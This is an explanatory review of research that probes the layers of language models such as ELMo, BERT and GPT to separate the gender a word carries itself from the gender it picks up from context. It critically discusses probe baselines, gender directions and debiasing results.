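# Gender from the word and gender from its context: what probing the layers of language models shows

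## How a word's vector can hold gender that the word does not state

A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to occur in a text. To do this, it turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. Researchers can read gender, among other properties, from these vectors. Some of this gender information comes from the word itself and some from the sentence around it, and since 2019 researchers have run experiments to try to tell the two apart.

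Older systems such as GloVe (2014) use static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. Later models use contextual embeddings, which are computed anew for each occurrence of a word. In the sentences "The engineer lost her keys" and "The engineer lost his keys", the word "engineer" states no gender, and GloVe gives it the same vector in both. In BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, the two occurrences of "engineer" start with the same vector but end up with different ones, because one sentence contains "her" and the other "his". This difference is a contextual gender signal. The vector for "engineer" may also lean male in any sentence, because the texts that models learn from mention male engineers more often than female ones. This leaning is a lexical gender signal. Both signals are in the same vector, and no part of it is labeled as one or the other.

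### Tokens, layers and the two ways a vector changes

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A common word is often a single token, but a rare name may be several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model looks up a stored vector for each token, and this input vector is layer 0. In BERT, it is the sum of three parts, which represent the token, its position, and the segment of text it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). "Engineer" is the second word of both example sentences, so all three parts are the same and the layer-0 vectors are identical. If "engineer" came at the end of one sentence, the position part would differ for a reason unrelated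 to gender, which is a good reason to compare sentences that differ in a single word.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller of the two original BERT models. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds something to the vector it receives. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector v of a token at layer l is

vₗ = vₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where a is the contribution of attention and f that of the feed-forward block.

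Attention copies information from one token to another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. An attention block consists of several parallel heads. Each head computes a query for the token it is updating and a key for every token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the larger that token's weight, and the weights sum to one. The head multiplies each token's vector by its weight and by a learned matrix, then adds up the results. If a head in the first layer gives "her" a weight of 0.3 when it updates "engineer", it multiplies the vector of "her", with any gender information it holds, by 0.3 as part of this sum. Gender information can also reach "engineer" indirectly, moving from "her" to "keys" in the first layer and from "keys" to "engineer" in the second.

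The feed-forward block can add associations that the model learned in training, but it cannot bring in information from other positions in the text. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer design that BERT and its successors are based on, describes the block as applied to "each position separately and identically". Geva and colleagues measured the added associations in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two models from 2019 and 2021. They converted a subject's vector at each layer into its 50 closest vocabulary items and counted how many of these occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the average of the subject's input vectors, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. It rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. When they set the output of one kind of block to zero for ten layers at a time, they found that the early feed-forward blocks were the main source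 of the increase.

If a first name's female association becomes readable only at layer 3, for example, it need not have come from the sentence. A feed-forward block may have supplied it, or attention may have assembled it from the pieces of the name. Layer 0 is free of context, but it does not necessarily contain everything that the word contributes. The roles of these blocks also differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models. They confirmed the role of early feed-forward blocks in the GPT and Llama families, but found that early attention blocks contributed more in Qwen-based models. Both papers tested facts about named subjects, not gender, so their findings plausibly extend to the gender of names but are only indirect evidence for it.

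### Which words a token can draw on

Models differ in which part of the sentence can reach a given token, and the example pair comes out differently in each type.

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released ELMo in 2018, before BERT. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) describes the model, which has no attention blocks. Layer 0 builds a vector from the word's letters alone. The two layers above it are recurrent, which means they read the text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Each has a forward half that reads from left to right and a backward half that reads from right to left, and the model joins the two resulting vectors end to end. When the forward half reaches "engineer", it has read only "The", while the backward half has already read "keys", "her" and "lost". Any difference between the vectors of "engineer"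 in the two sentences must therefore be in the backward half.

ELMo's layer 0 seems to hold gender, even though it works from spelling and a similar layer did poorly on a test of meaning. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) tested such layers on word analogies. Layer 0 of a four-layer relative of ELMo solved 74.2% of the grammatical analogies (bird is to birds as goat is to goats) but only 11.5% of those that depend on meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway), compared with 79.2% for GloVe. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) nevertheless reports a strong gender subspace in ELMo's context-free layer, which it numbers 1 instead of 0, using only the difference between the vectors of "he" and "she". Because those two words state gender outright, the finding is less surprising than it would be for job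 titles.

BERT is an encoder model, so at every layer, each token's vector can include information from the words on both sides of it. The vector for "engineer" can therefore pick up gender from "her" as early as layer 1, and at each later layer. Devlin and colleagues made this possible by changing the training task. They hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides, whereas earlier models were trained to predict the next word from the preceding ones.

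GPT-2, Llama and most current chat models are left-to-right models, in which a token can draw only on earlier tokens. In the example pair, "engineer" comes before the pronoun, so its vector is identical in the two sentences at every layer. Likewise, in "Alex said that she was late", the vector of "Alex" cannot reflect "she", however large the model is. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) work around this limit in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. They feed the model the same text twice and take the vectors from the second copy, where even early words can draw on the whole of the first. A second mention of "Alex" could therefore hold the gender of the pronoun. A test of context in a left-to-right model has to put the cue, the word that states the person's gender, before the word under study.

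Even where a noun's vector can take in information from a pronoun, finding the pronoun's gender there does not prove that the model has worked out whom the pronoun refers to. "Her" may refer to someone else, and its gender may enter the vector for "engineer" only because the two words are close together. The vectors do hold some information about reference, though. In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, Peters and colleagues matched each pronoun to the earlier noun with the most similar vector, considering only nouns that agreed with it in number. At the best layers, this picked the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases, slightly better than the 47% from always choosing the first such noun in the sentence.

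### Stated gender, stereotype and noun class

In this research, "gender" means several things, which affect a word's vector differently. Cao and Daumé (2019) separate them in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a paper on how programs link pronouns to people. A word can state gender. "Mother" states it as part of its meaning, and "she" states the gender of the person it refers to. A word can also suggest gender without stating it. Many speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" says so. In a vector, such a suggestion is a stereotype association, which is a lexical gender signal on a word that does not state gender.

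Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that determine the form of articles and adjectives, so Spanish speakers say "la mesa" for the table and "el libro" for the book. For things without sex, the class carries no social meaning, and the annotation guidelines *ConGA* (2026) conclude that such nouns are not useful for measuring social bias. With nouns for people, the class often matches the person's gender, so the two are hard to separate. The word "enfermera" (female nurse) is grammatically feminine, indicates that the nurse is a woman, and names a job stereotypically associated with women.

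Nearly all the experiments classify people as female or male. The classifier must give one of these answers even for non-binary people and people who go by "they", so its output cannot describe them. In this research, a name's gender is a statistical association in some body of data, not the identity of anyone who has the name. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that these associations vary by place and change over time. Parents tend to give the names Andrea and Nicola to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany, and Alex has no single association in the United States and Canada. One evaluation the paper cites compared people's own answers about their gender and race with what tools guessed from their names, and found overall error rates from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool. These problems are less damaging for the study of vectors than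 for the classification of people, because the study of vectors is about the association itself, but it still matters whose data supplied the labels.

### Probes, and what their accuracy is worth

Researchers usually look for gender in a word's vector with a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input and outputs "female" or "male". They run labelled sentences through the language model, save the chosen word's vector at one layer, train the probe on some of these vectors and test it on the rest. Training the probe does not change the language model. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows how the probe's accuracy varies with depth.

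*It's How You Ask* (2026) tested whether probes could detect the gender of the name at the end of a message in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a left-to-right model with 28 layers. It used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 0.717 at layer 5 and stayed between 0.61 and 0.68 at most later layers. However, the probes took as input the average of all the token vectors in the message, so the name contributed only a small part. Probing the name's vector alone might well give higher accuracy.

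A probe's accuracy means little without the score that guessing would reach. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) counted about 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones in the news text used to train ELMo. On examples in that proportion, a classifier that always answered "male" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore balanced the data for their own probe. They took sentences such as "the engineer went back to her home", labelled the vector of "engineer" as female, and added a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. Chance was then 50%, and the probe reached 95.1% on male examples and 80.6% on female ones. Because the swap also makes each job title occur equally often with both labels, a probe gains nothing by learning that engineers are usually men and has to rely on information from the context.

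Without such a swap, a probe can score well by memorising words. If "nurse" is mostly female in both the training and test data, the probe need only recognise "nurse". A study therefore needs a baseline as well as a chance level. One option is to run the same probe on layer 0 or on static embeddings, and stricter methods subtract what the word alone contributes. Another is the control task, one of several remedies that Ferrando and colleagues describe. The researcher randomises the labels and retrains the probe. If it still does well, its accuracy comes more from its own capacity to learn than from the content of the vectors. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) point out in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of some 150 studies of BERT, that this is a greater concern with a powerful probe. They add that the model may not use a pattern that a probe can read. To test this, researchers have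 to alter the vector and see whether the output changes.

### Gender as a direction

A probe assigns a label, but researchers often want a quantity. To get one, they look for a gender direction, a line in the vector space along which female and male examples separate. The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average vector of the male examples from that of the female examples and scales the result to length one, giving a vector g. The gender score of any vector v is its projection on that line, the dot product v·g. In a toy space with two numbers per vector, if the female mean is (3, 1) and the male mean is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) and g is (1, 0). A vector (2.4, 5) for "engineer" then scores 2.4, slightly to the female side of 2, the midpoint between the scores of the two means. Its second number has no effect on the score.

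The difference of means picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets on average. If the female sentences happen to be about hospitals, the direction will partly represent hospitals as well as gender. Matched pairs reduce this risk. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) subtracts the vectors within pairs such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman", and takes the principal components of the differences, the lines along which they vary most. It does the same with random words for comparison. The third method uses a linear probe, whose weights define a boundary between the classes. The gender direction is at right angles to that boundary.

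The examples used to find a gender direction matter at least as much as the method. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a direction for words that state gender. Zhao and colleagues instead took 400 pairs of gender-swapped sentences and subtracted the vectors of the same job title in each pair, which gives directions for what the context changes. They found two main components in ELMo, whereas GloVe has one. A direction from pronouns may differ from one based on job titles, so a low score on either does not show that a vector is free of gender. Some studies use several directions together, called a gender subspace. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) projects Dutch job titles onto such a subspace.

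In languages with noun classes the direction needs a further correction. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) worked with static embeddings and found that a classifier could predict a noun's class from its vector with an accuracy of 0.92 in Spanish and 0.83 in French. A gender direction built from word pairs in these languages may therefore mix the gender of people with the class of nouns. The paper's remedy is to subtract the overlap. If d is the direction from the word pairs and c the direction for noun class, scaled to length one, then

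d′ = d − (d·c)c

is at right angles to c, and a noun no longer scores as female merely because its vector lies further along the class direction.

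## Two gender components in ELMo's vectors for occupation words

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues found two gender components in ELMo's vectors for occupation words. They took 400 sentences with at least one gendered word from OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of annotated texts, and paired each with a gender-swapped version. They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences between the occupation word's vectors in the two versions.

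To interpret these components, Zhao and colleagues projected occupation words from a few other sentences onto them. The sentences came from WinoBias, a test set in which each sentence has two occupations and a pronoun, as in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake". The first component separated sentences with a male pronoun from sentences with a female one. The second grouped "lawyer" with "developer" and "cashier" with "nurse". They concluded that the first component seems to represent gender from the context and the second the gender of the occupation itself. If they are right, the first is a contextual gender signal and the second is a stereotype association.

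The comparison with GloVe's single component is not quite like for like. That component comes from earlier work on pairs of different words, such as "he" and "she". In GloVe, the two vectors for "developer" would be identical, so there would be no difference to analyse.

### What can be left after subtraction

The second half of the conclusion has a problem. Let b be whatever the occupation word's vector has in common in the two versions, and c the part that depends on the pronoun. Then

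v(she) − v(he) = (b + c(she)) − (b + c(he)) = c(she) − c(he)

and b, which includes any fixed leaning of "nurse" toward female, cancels. A component of the differences cannot be the occupation's own gender in any direct sense. It can only describe how the effect of the pronoun varies from one sentence to another.

The occupation's own gender comes back at the next step, because the plot shows whole vectors rather than differences. Suppose b is (1, 3) for "nurse" and (1, −3) for "developer". A sentence with "she" adds (2, −1) to "nurse" and (2, 1) to "developer", and a sentence with "he" adds the opposite. The differences between the "she" and "he" vectors are then (4, −2) for "nurse" and (4, 2) for "developer". They agree in the first number and vary in the second, so the two components lie along the two axes, provided that the analysis does not first subtract the average difference, which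 would remove the shared effect of the pronoun. On the second axis, "nurse" scores 2 or 4 and "developer" −2 or −4. The plot sorts the occupations by b, although b did not affect the axis. If the two words exchanged their values of b, the components would be the same and the order would flip.

So the plot may well show a real stereotype association, but the evidence for it is the order of a few words, not the component analysis. Zhao and colleagues describe the pattern as qualitative and name four occupations. A line drawn at random would separate two male jobs from two female ones a third of the time. WinoBias gives the percentage of women in each of its 40 occupations, so a stronger test would correlate those percentages with the occupations' scores on the second component. *Is She Even Relevant?* later studied the same question in a Dutch model, where "she" often doesn't change the job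 title's vector.

ELMo's design may explain why there are two components, whether or not the vectors also encode occupational gender. One half of each vector comes from processing the sentence forward and the other from processing it backward. Swapping a pronoun that comes before the occupation word can therefore change only the forward half, and swapping one that comes after it can change only the backward half. These two kinds of difference are at right angles, so a collection that includes both would tend to produce two components even if the pronoun had the same effect on every occupation.

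This would also fit the plot. In the WinoBias example the pronoun follows both occupations, so it can change their vectors only in the backward half. A component in the forward half would be unaffected by the pronoun and would show only differences due to the occupations themselves and the words before them. This is a conjecture, since Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of their 400 sentences had the gendered word on each side. Analysing the two halves separately would settle it.

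### One component when the gendered word itself changes

In *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Christine Basta, Marta Costa-jussà and Noe Casas also computed differences between ELMo vectors from sentences and their gender-swapped versions, but they used the vectors of the swapped words, such as "he" and "she", instead of those of occupation words. In sentences from a news corpus of about 465,000 lines, one component dominated these differences, though less strongly than in static embeddings. Differences between random words had no dominant component.

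They regard this as similar to what Zhao and colleagues found, but the two procedures measure different things. The vectors for "he" and "she" differ before any context is added, and that lexical difference is available to both halves of ELMo's vector wherever the word appears, so one would expect a single strong direction. Finding one is little evidence about whether the gender information that a nearby occupation word picks up from its context lies along one direction or two.

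In BERT, a second component was mostly redundant. To find the components, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, wrote two sentences that differ only in 11 gendered words and, at every layer, subtracted the vectors at each position, including those of neutral words. They then tested how well each component separated 404 female words from 595 male ones. The first did well at all layers, and the second did equally well in the middle layers. But in those layers the second component was also closer to the main gender direction of layer 0, so they concluded that it added hardly any gender information, and they kept only one direction per layer. Because their differences mix gendered words with neutral ones, the result does not rule out a separate component for occupations.

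A component may not represent the property that a researcher chose the words to capture. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, pooled the contextual vectors of "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" and expected a good gender direction. In both ELMo and BERT, the first component separated adults from children. Subtracting within pairs, which they had not done, would have removed much of the age difference. But their ELMo vectors for "man" and "woman" also failed to separate along the first two components of "male" and "female", perhaps because writers seldom use "male" and "female" as nouns for people. The same caution applies to the gender directions that researchers compute in recent models, for instance to score first names.

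### Predicting the person's gender from the occupation word

Zhao and colleagues' probe is the better evidence that ELMo carries gender from the context into its vectors for occupation words. They trained it on OntoNotes sentences and gender-swapped copies of them, and its accuracy was 95.1% on male contexts and 80.6% on female ones. Before adding the swapped copies, they had 539 sentences for training and 62 for testing. The probe was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, so it could also use patterns that do not lie along a single direction.

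Zhao and colleagues infer from a 14-point gap in the probe's accuracy that ELMo represents male gender more accurately than female. With 62 test sentences of each kind, the probe classified about 59 male and 50 female sentences correctly, a difference of nine sentences. Treating the sentences as independent gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 26 points for the gap, so the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Part of the gap may also come from the probe rather than from ELMo. The probe classified about 71 of the 124 sentences as male, and a boundary slightly closer to the male examples would have raised its accuracy on female sentences and lowered it on male ones.

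The most obvious explanation for the gap is ELMo's training text, in which male pronouns outnumber female ones by more than three to one. Even with stereotypically female occupations, male pronouns appeared 81,000 times and female pronouns only 36,000 times. For stereotypically male occupations, the counts were 170,000 and 33,000. ELMo therefore had far fewer examples from which to learn what a female pronoun implies about a job title. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, since nobody in this study trained a second ELMo on balanced text to see whether the gap would close.

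Because the swap removes any advantage from knowing the occupation, this probe cannot detect stereotype associations. Basta and her colleagues looked for those more directly. They took ELMo's vectors for professions from sentences without words such as "she" or "man", and computed the direct bias, which is the average absolute cosine between the professions' vectors w and the gender direction g:

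direct bias = (1/N) Σ |cos(w, g)|

It was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for word2vec, a static embedding from 2013. They read the drop as a sign that contextual embeddings are less biased by this measure. But some of the drop may be due to ELMo's vectors having more dimensions. Two random vectors have an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 in 300 dimensions, the number in word2vec, and about 0.025 in 1,024 dimensions, the number in an ELMo layer.

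Their other tests do not all point the same way. They used words that lean strongly male or female in static embeddings, such as "cigar" and "bridal", and took each word's ELMo vector from one random sentence:

| Test | ELMo | Static embeddings | Debiased static embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into two clusters without labels | 70.1% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifying 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 85.56% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
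| Correlation between a profession's bias and that of its nearest neighbours | 0.89 | 0.774 | 0.606 |

The classifier could not succeed by memorising words, because the test words were not in its training data. Its 85.56% accuracy therefore shows that a shared pattern of gender association remains in ELMo. It is hard to tell how much of that pattern comes from the words themselves rather than their contexts, because a sentence containing "bridal" is likely to mention a woman, and these tests, unlike the direct bias measure, did not exclude such sentences.

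### Averaging the two versions

Zhao and colleagues also tested how these signals affect a program that uses the vectors. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing programs that link pronouns to people, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It classes 40 occupations as male or female from US labour statistics, in which 2% of carpenters and 95% of secretaries, for example, are women. Every sentence appears with both a male and a female pronoun. In the example about the developer and the secretary, the secretary made the mistake either way, so "she" matches the stereotype and "he" goes against it. The gap is the difference in F1 between sentences that match the stereotype and sentences that go against it. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of correct links a program finds with the share of its links that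 are correct.

On sentences where only the meaning shows whom the pronoun refers to, a system with GloVe vectors scored 76.0 when the correct answer fit the gender stereotype and 49.4 when it went against it, a gap of 26.6 points. A newer system that added ELMo scored 79.1 and 49.5, a gap of 29.6 points. Almost all the improvement was on the stereotypical sentences. The introduction to the 2019 paper describes the disparity as nearly 30% higher than with GloVe, but by these figures it is about 11% higher. On sentences where grammar also helps, such as "The developer met the secretary and thanked her", the newer system's gap was 7.1 points, compared with 13.5 for the GloVe system.

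Neutralization is an attempt to remove the bias without retraining the system. For each test sentence, Zhao and colleagues made the gender-swapped version, ran both through ELMo, and gave the system the average of each word's two vectors. In the notation used above, the average is

b + (c(she) + c(he)) / 2

The difference between the two contexts disappears, but b remains, along with any stereotype association in it. Two variants of the method left gaps of 14.3 and 11.1 points on the sentences that depend on meaning. The gap fell below 2 points on the sentences where grammar helps. Zhao and colleagues concluded that neutralization works only for the simpler cases.

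The remaining gap of 11 to 14 points means that some input other than ELMo's vectors must still distinguish the pronouns. Averaging produces the same ELMo vectors for the "he" sentence and the "she" sentence, so a system with no other input would give the same answer to both, and the gap would be zero. Peters and colleagues explain that a system normally joins the ELMo vector to a context-independent one, built from static embeddings and sometimes from the word's letters, and the pronouns probably differ in this second vector. The system can then match the pronoun's gender with the occupation's stereotype association, which averaging leaves in place. The gap is thus good evidence that a lexical gender signal survives neutralization, but it does not show how much of that signal is in ELMo's vectors and how much in GloVe's.

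GloVe may account for a large share of the gap. In their 2018 paper, Zhao and colleagues replaced the older system's GloVe vectors with versions that other researchers had debiased for gender, and the gap fell from 21.3 points to 7.9. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) describes a similar experiment on a system that also had contextual embeddings, in which debiasing only the static embeddings reduced the gap on WinoBias.

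Data augmentation had the largest effect. Zhao and colleagues retrained the ELMo-based system on OntoNotes and a gender-swapped copy, and used debiased GloVe vectors. The gap shrank to 1.0 point, while the score on ordinary text fell by 1.7 points. ELMo itself did not change, so its vectors presumably held as much gender information as before, but the system had stopped relying on it to choose between the two people. A WinoBias gap therefore measures how a system uses gender information and is a poor guide to how much of it the vectors hold.

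### Which layers the gender came from

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Basta and her colleagues report which of ELMo's layers their vectors came from, so their results cannot show how gender changes with depth. The usual ELMo vector is a mixture. Peters and colleagues define it as

γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

where h is the word's vector at each layer, the weights s sum to one, and each application learns its own weights and its own scaling factor γ. For the differences between occupation words, one thing does follow from the design. Layer 0 sees only the letters of the word, so h₀ is the same in both versions and cancels. Both of the components that Zhao and colleagues found must come from layers 1 and 2, in unknown proportions.

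Sunipa Dev and colleagues did separate the layers in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*. They trained a model on ELMo's vectors to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel", so the right answer is "neutral". Over about two million such pairs, the model favoured "neutral" in only 39.1% of cases. When they removed the direction between "he" and "she" from layer 0, let ELMo compute the upper layers from the result, and retrained the model, the figure rose to 50.2%. When they instead removed a gender direction from all three layers after ELMo had computed them, it was only 41.9%, and removing a random direction gave a similar 41.2%. Much of the stereotype in these judgements seems to enter through the occupation word's own input vector, which is the part that cancels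 in the differences and survives the averaging.

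## Reading one word's gender from the vectors of its neighbours

Job titles are poor words for testing what context contributes, because many carry gender stereotypes of their own. An article such as "the" or a verb such as "betrayed" has little or no such association, so if a probe can detect from the vector of "betrayed" that a woman did the betraying, the information must have come from another word. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, ran this test on BERT, ELMo and GPT (the 2018 left-to-right model that preceded GPT-2).

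### Five words, with the gender in one of them

Every sentence has an article, a subject, a verb, an article and an object. For "The waitress betrayed the judge" the right answer is "female", and for "The waiter betrayed the judge" it is "male". Klafka and Ettinger chose 100 gendered nouns, some with a gendered form ("actress") and some without ("sister"), and 100 words of every other kind. From these they generated 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences, balanced between the genders so that chance accuracy is 50%. In a second set, the gendered noun is the object.

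Each probe takes one vector per sentence, always from the same position, so one probe trains only on verbs and another only on objects. The vectors come from the final layer, which is layer 12 in BERT and GPT and layer 2 in ELMo. Vectors from the layer below gave the same overall pattern. Each probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and smaller and larger networks performed similarly. Klafka and Ettinger repeated each test 50 times, leaving out occasional runs that stayed at chance while the others did well.

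As a control, they trained the same probes on GloVe vectors. If "betrayed" occurred mostly with female subjects, a probe could beat chance from the word's fixed vector alone. The GloVe probe stayed at chance on every word except the gendered noun itself, which rules out such lexical leakage. "Judge" may still lean male, but as in the gender-swapped sentences of Zhao and colleagues, this doesn't help the probe. Any accuracy above chance on the other four words with the language model's vectors must therefore come from context.

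The GloVe probes would miss a pattern in a combination of words, such as a certain subject tending to occur with female objects after a certain verb. GPT's vector for the second "the" can contain information from all of the first four words, so a probe on it could detect such a pattern, but that probe was still at chance on the gender of the object that followed.

### Three models, three patterns

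For the gender of the subject, the results were as follows:

| Word probed | BERT | ELMo | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "the" | about 75% | weak | chance |
| Subject noun | near perfect | weak | near perfect |
| Verb | about 75% | strong | near perfect |
| Second "the" | about 75% | strong | near perfect |
| Object noun | about 75% | strong | near perfect, slightly lower |

GPT processes text from left to right, so the probe has to be at chance on the first "the". ELMo's pattern may also come from reading direction. The probe did well on the words after the subject, which depend on ELMo's forward half for the subject's gender, and badly on the first "the", which depends on the backward half. When the object was the gendered noun, every other word depended on the backward half, and ELMo's results were weak again. This would follow if the forward half passes gender along and the backward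 half mostly does not. It would not explain the weak result on the subject noun itself, since the forward half has already processed "waitress" at that point. Klafka and Ettinger do not explain it either.

BERT's 75% is low compared with its results for other properties. Klafka and Ettinger also probed for number (one lawyer or several) and animacy (a turtle or a car). In BERT and ELMo, the subject's number and animacy were easy to read from every word, though less so from the object noun. BERT's vectors for neighbouring words therefore do contain information about a noun, but less about its gender. This may be because the subject's number determines the form of a present-tense verb and its animacy limits which verbs make sense, whereas gender rarely affects any word except a pronoun. The comparison with number is more reliable than the one with animacy, because the animacy task required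 some implausible sentences, such as "The car betrayed the judge", and a probe might detect the oddity instead of the animacy.

What a model learns to predict seems to affect how much it spreads a word's gender to the vectors of neighbouring words. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) probed translation systems for gender, including in words that occur equally often with each label. The English–German system did about 30% better than the systems for other language pairs, despite similar amounts of training data from the same domain.

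The object's gender was again hard to read from BERT's vectors for every word except the object itself. With GPT, it was hard to read even from the object's vector. In the final layer, that vector contained more readable information about the gender of the subject, three words earlier, than about the gender of the object.

All three models date from 2018. In *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues later ran 208 tasks, including the gender tasks, on 59 models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Their main comparisons combine the gender tasks with dozens of others on meaning, so they do not show whether gender still spreads to neighbouring words less than number does.

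### Does the probe find gender, or the word "waitress"?

A probe could score well on these tasks without finding a representation of gender in the vector. Suppose the vector of "betrayed" contains a compressed copy of its neighbour, "waitress". The probe can then learn from the training sentences that "waitress" goes with the label "female", just as it could learn any other label. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, call this the context-only hypothesis and argue that a probing study should be able to reject it. The gender task does not rule it out, because with 100 nouns in 4,000 sentences, each noun occurs about 40 times in training, and Klafka and Ettinger do not report keeping the test nouns out of the training sentences.

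To find out how much a vector reveals about its neighbours, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name the exact word up to three places away. They used ordinary English text, with 43,124 training examples and 8,282 possible answers:

| Vectors | Previous word | Next word | Two places away | Three places away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 0 | 11.3% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 43.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
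| ELMo, layer 2 | 34.9% | 33.7% | 15.9% | 10.1% |
| BERT, best layer for each | 51.2% | 62.3% | 24.2% | 14.7% |

The layer-0 scores show how often a probe can guess the neighbours from the word alone. The higher scores in the other layers are a conservative estimate of how often a probe could read a neighbour's gender, because confusing "waitress" with "waitresses" counts as an error here even though the gender is right.

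The usual safeguards do not resolve this objection. The GloVe control shows that the information came from other words, which Kunz and Kuhlmann do not dispute. Control tasks use random labels, so they test only how well the probe can memorise. Weakening the probe does not help much either. When Kunz and Kuhlmann cut the training data for two grammatical tasks to a few hundred examples, BERT's layer 0 outperformed layer 6, although layer 6 was better with more data.

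### What the follow-up tests settle

In one of two further tests that bear on the objection, Klafka and Ettinger had the probe pick the exact subject noun out of 30, so chance was about 3%. Its accuracy from the vectors of neighbouring words was far above chance but well below 100%. They concluded that the models pass on general properties of a word more reliably than its identity.

ELMo's results support this conclusion best. The subject was much harder to identify from the vectors of the second "the" and the object noun than from its own vector, but its gender was still easy to read from them. GPT's results also support the conclusion. A probe that could only recognise nouns, and guessed the gender when it failed, would have to recognise nearly all of them to be nearly perfect on gender. It could also succeed if it confused "waitress" only with nouns such as "actress", but then the vectors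 would be grouping nouns by gender, not just recording which noun the subject was.

BERT's result is weaker evidence that the neighbours' vectors encode gender separately from the noun's identity, because its score may come entirely from recognised nouns. A probe that recognised the noun in half the sentences and guessed in the rest would score 75%, the same as the probe scored on BERT's vectors. The subject's identity could also be read from BERT's vectors throughout the sentence.

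Neither comparison is exact, because picking one noun out of 30 is harder than sorting nouns into two groups. A fairer test would give the 100 nouns arbitrary labels and train the probe to predict them from the verb's vector. If the probe learned these labels as well as it learned gender, the noun's identity would be enough to explain the result.

The other follow-up test increased the distance between the words, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge". The verb is now four places from the subject instead of one, and the object noun is nine places away instead of three. The patterns hardly changed, apart from some losses on ELMo's object noun. This is good evidence that the gender signal does not depend on the words being close together. It does little to answer the objection, though, because information about a word's identity may persist over the same distance.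 In the five-word sentences, at least, that information could still be read from BERT's and GPT's vectors up to the last word.

The main finding holds despite this objection. If the vector for "betrayed" contains a copy of "waitress", it contains information about gender that the verb itself lacks, and this is a contextual gender signal however the probe extracts it. It is still uncertain whether the signal takes the same form for all female nouns, as it must if there is a gender direction.

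### The same question in translation and in newer models

In a French-to-English translation system, the French article alone could explain most of a probe's accuracy in predicting a noun's gender. *Screening Gender Transfer in Neural Machine Translation* (Wisniewski, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used 3,394 sentences such as "L'actrice a terminé son travail" (the actress has finished her work), half of them labelled feminine. A linear probe predicted the French noun's gender from the vector of the English word "the" at the start of the translation, with an accuracy of 87.7% to 92.0%, depending on the layer. "The" has no gender, so the signal must have come from the French sentence. In 2,620 of the sentences the French article is "la" or "le", which shows the noun's gender, and in the other 774 it is "l'", which does not. A probe that recovered only the article, and guessed after "l'", would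 be right 88.6% of the time.

The system also made poor use of the gender information that the probe could detect. It produced the right pronoun in 78.5% of the masculine sentences but only 26.3% of the feminine ones.

For left-to-right models, nobody can answer the objection by showing that a vector lacks the neighbour's identity. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different texts almost surely produce different vectors in these models. It also gives a method for recovering the exact text, which tries candidate tokens one position at a time until the resulting vector matches. The vector of "betrayed" after "waitress" therefore almost surely differs from the one after "actress", and whether the objection holds depends on how easily a small probe can use the difference.

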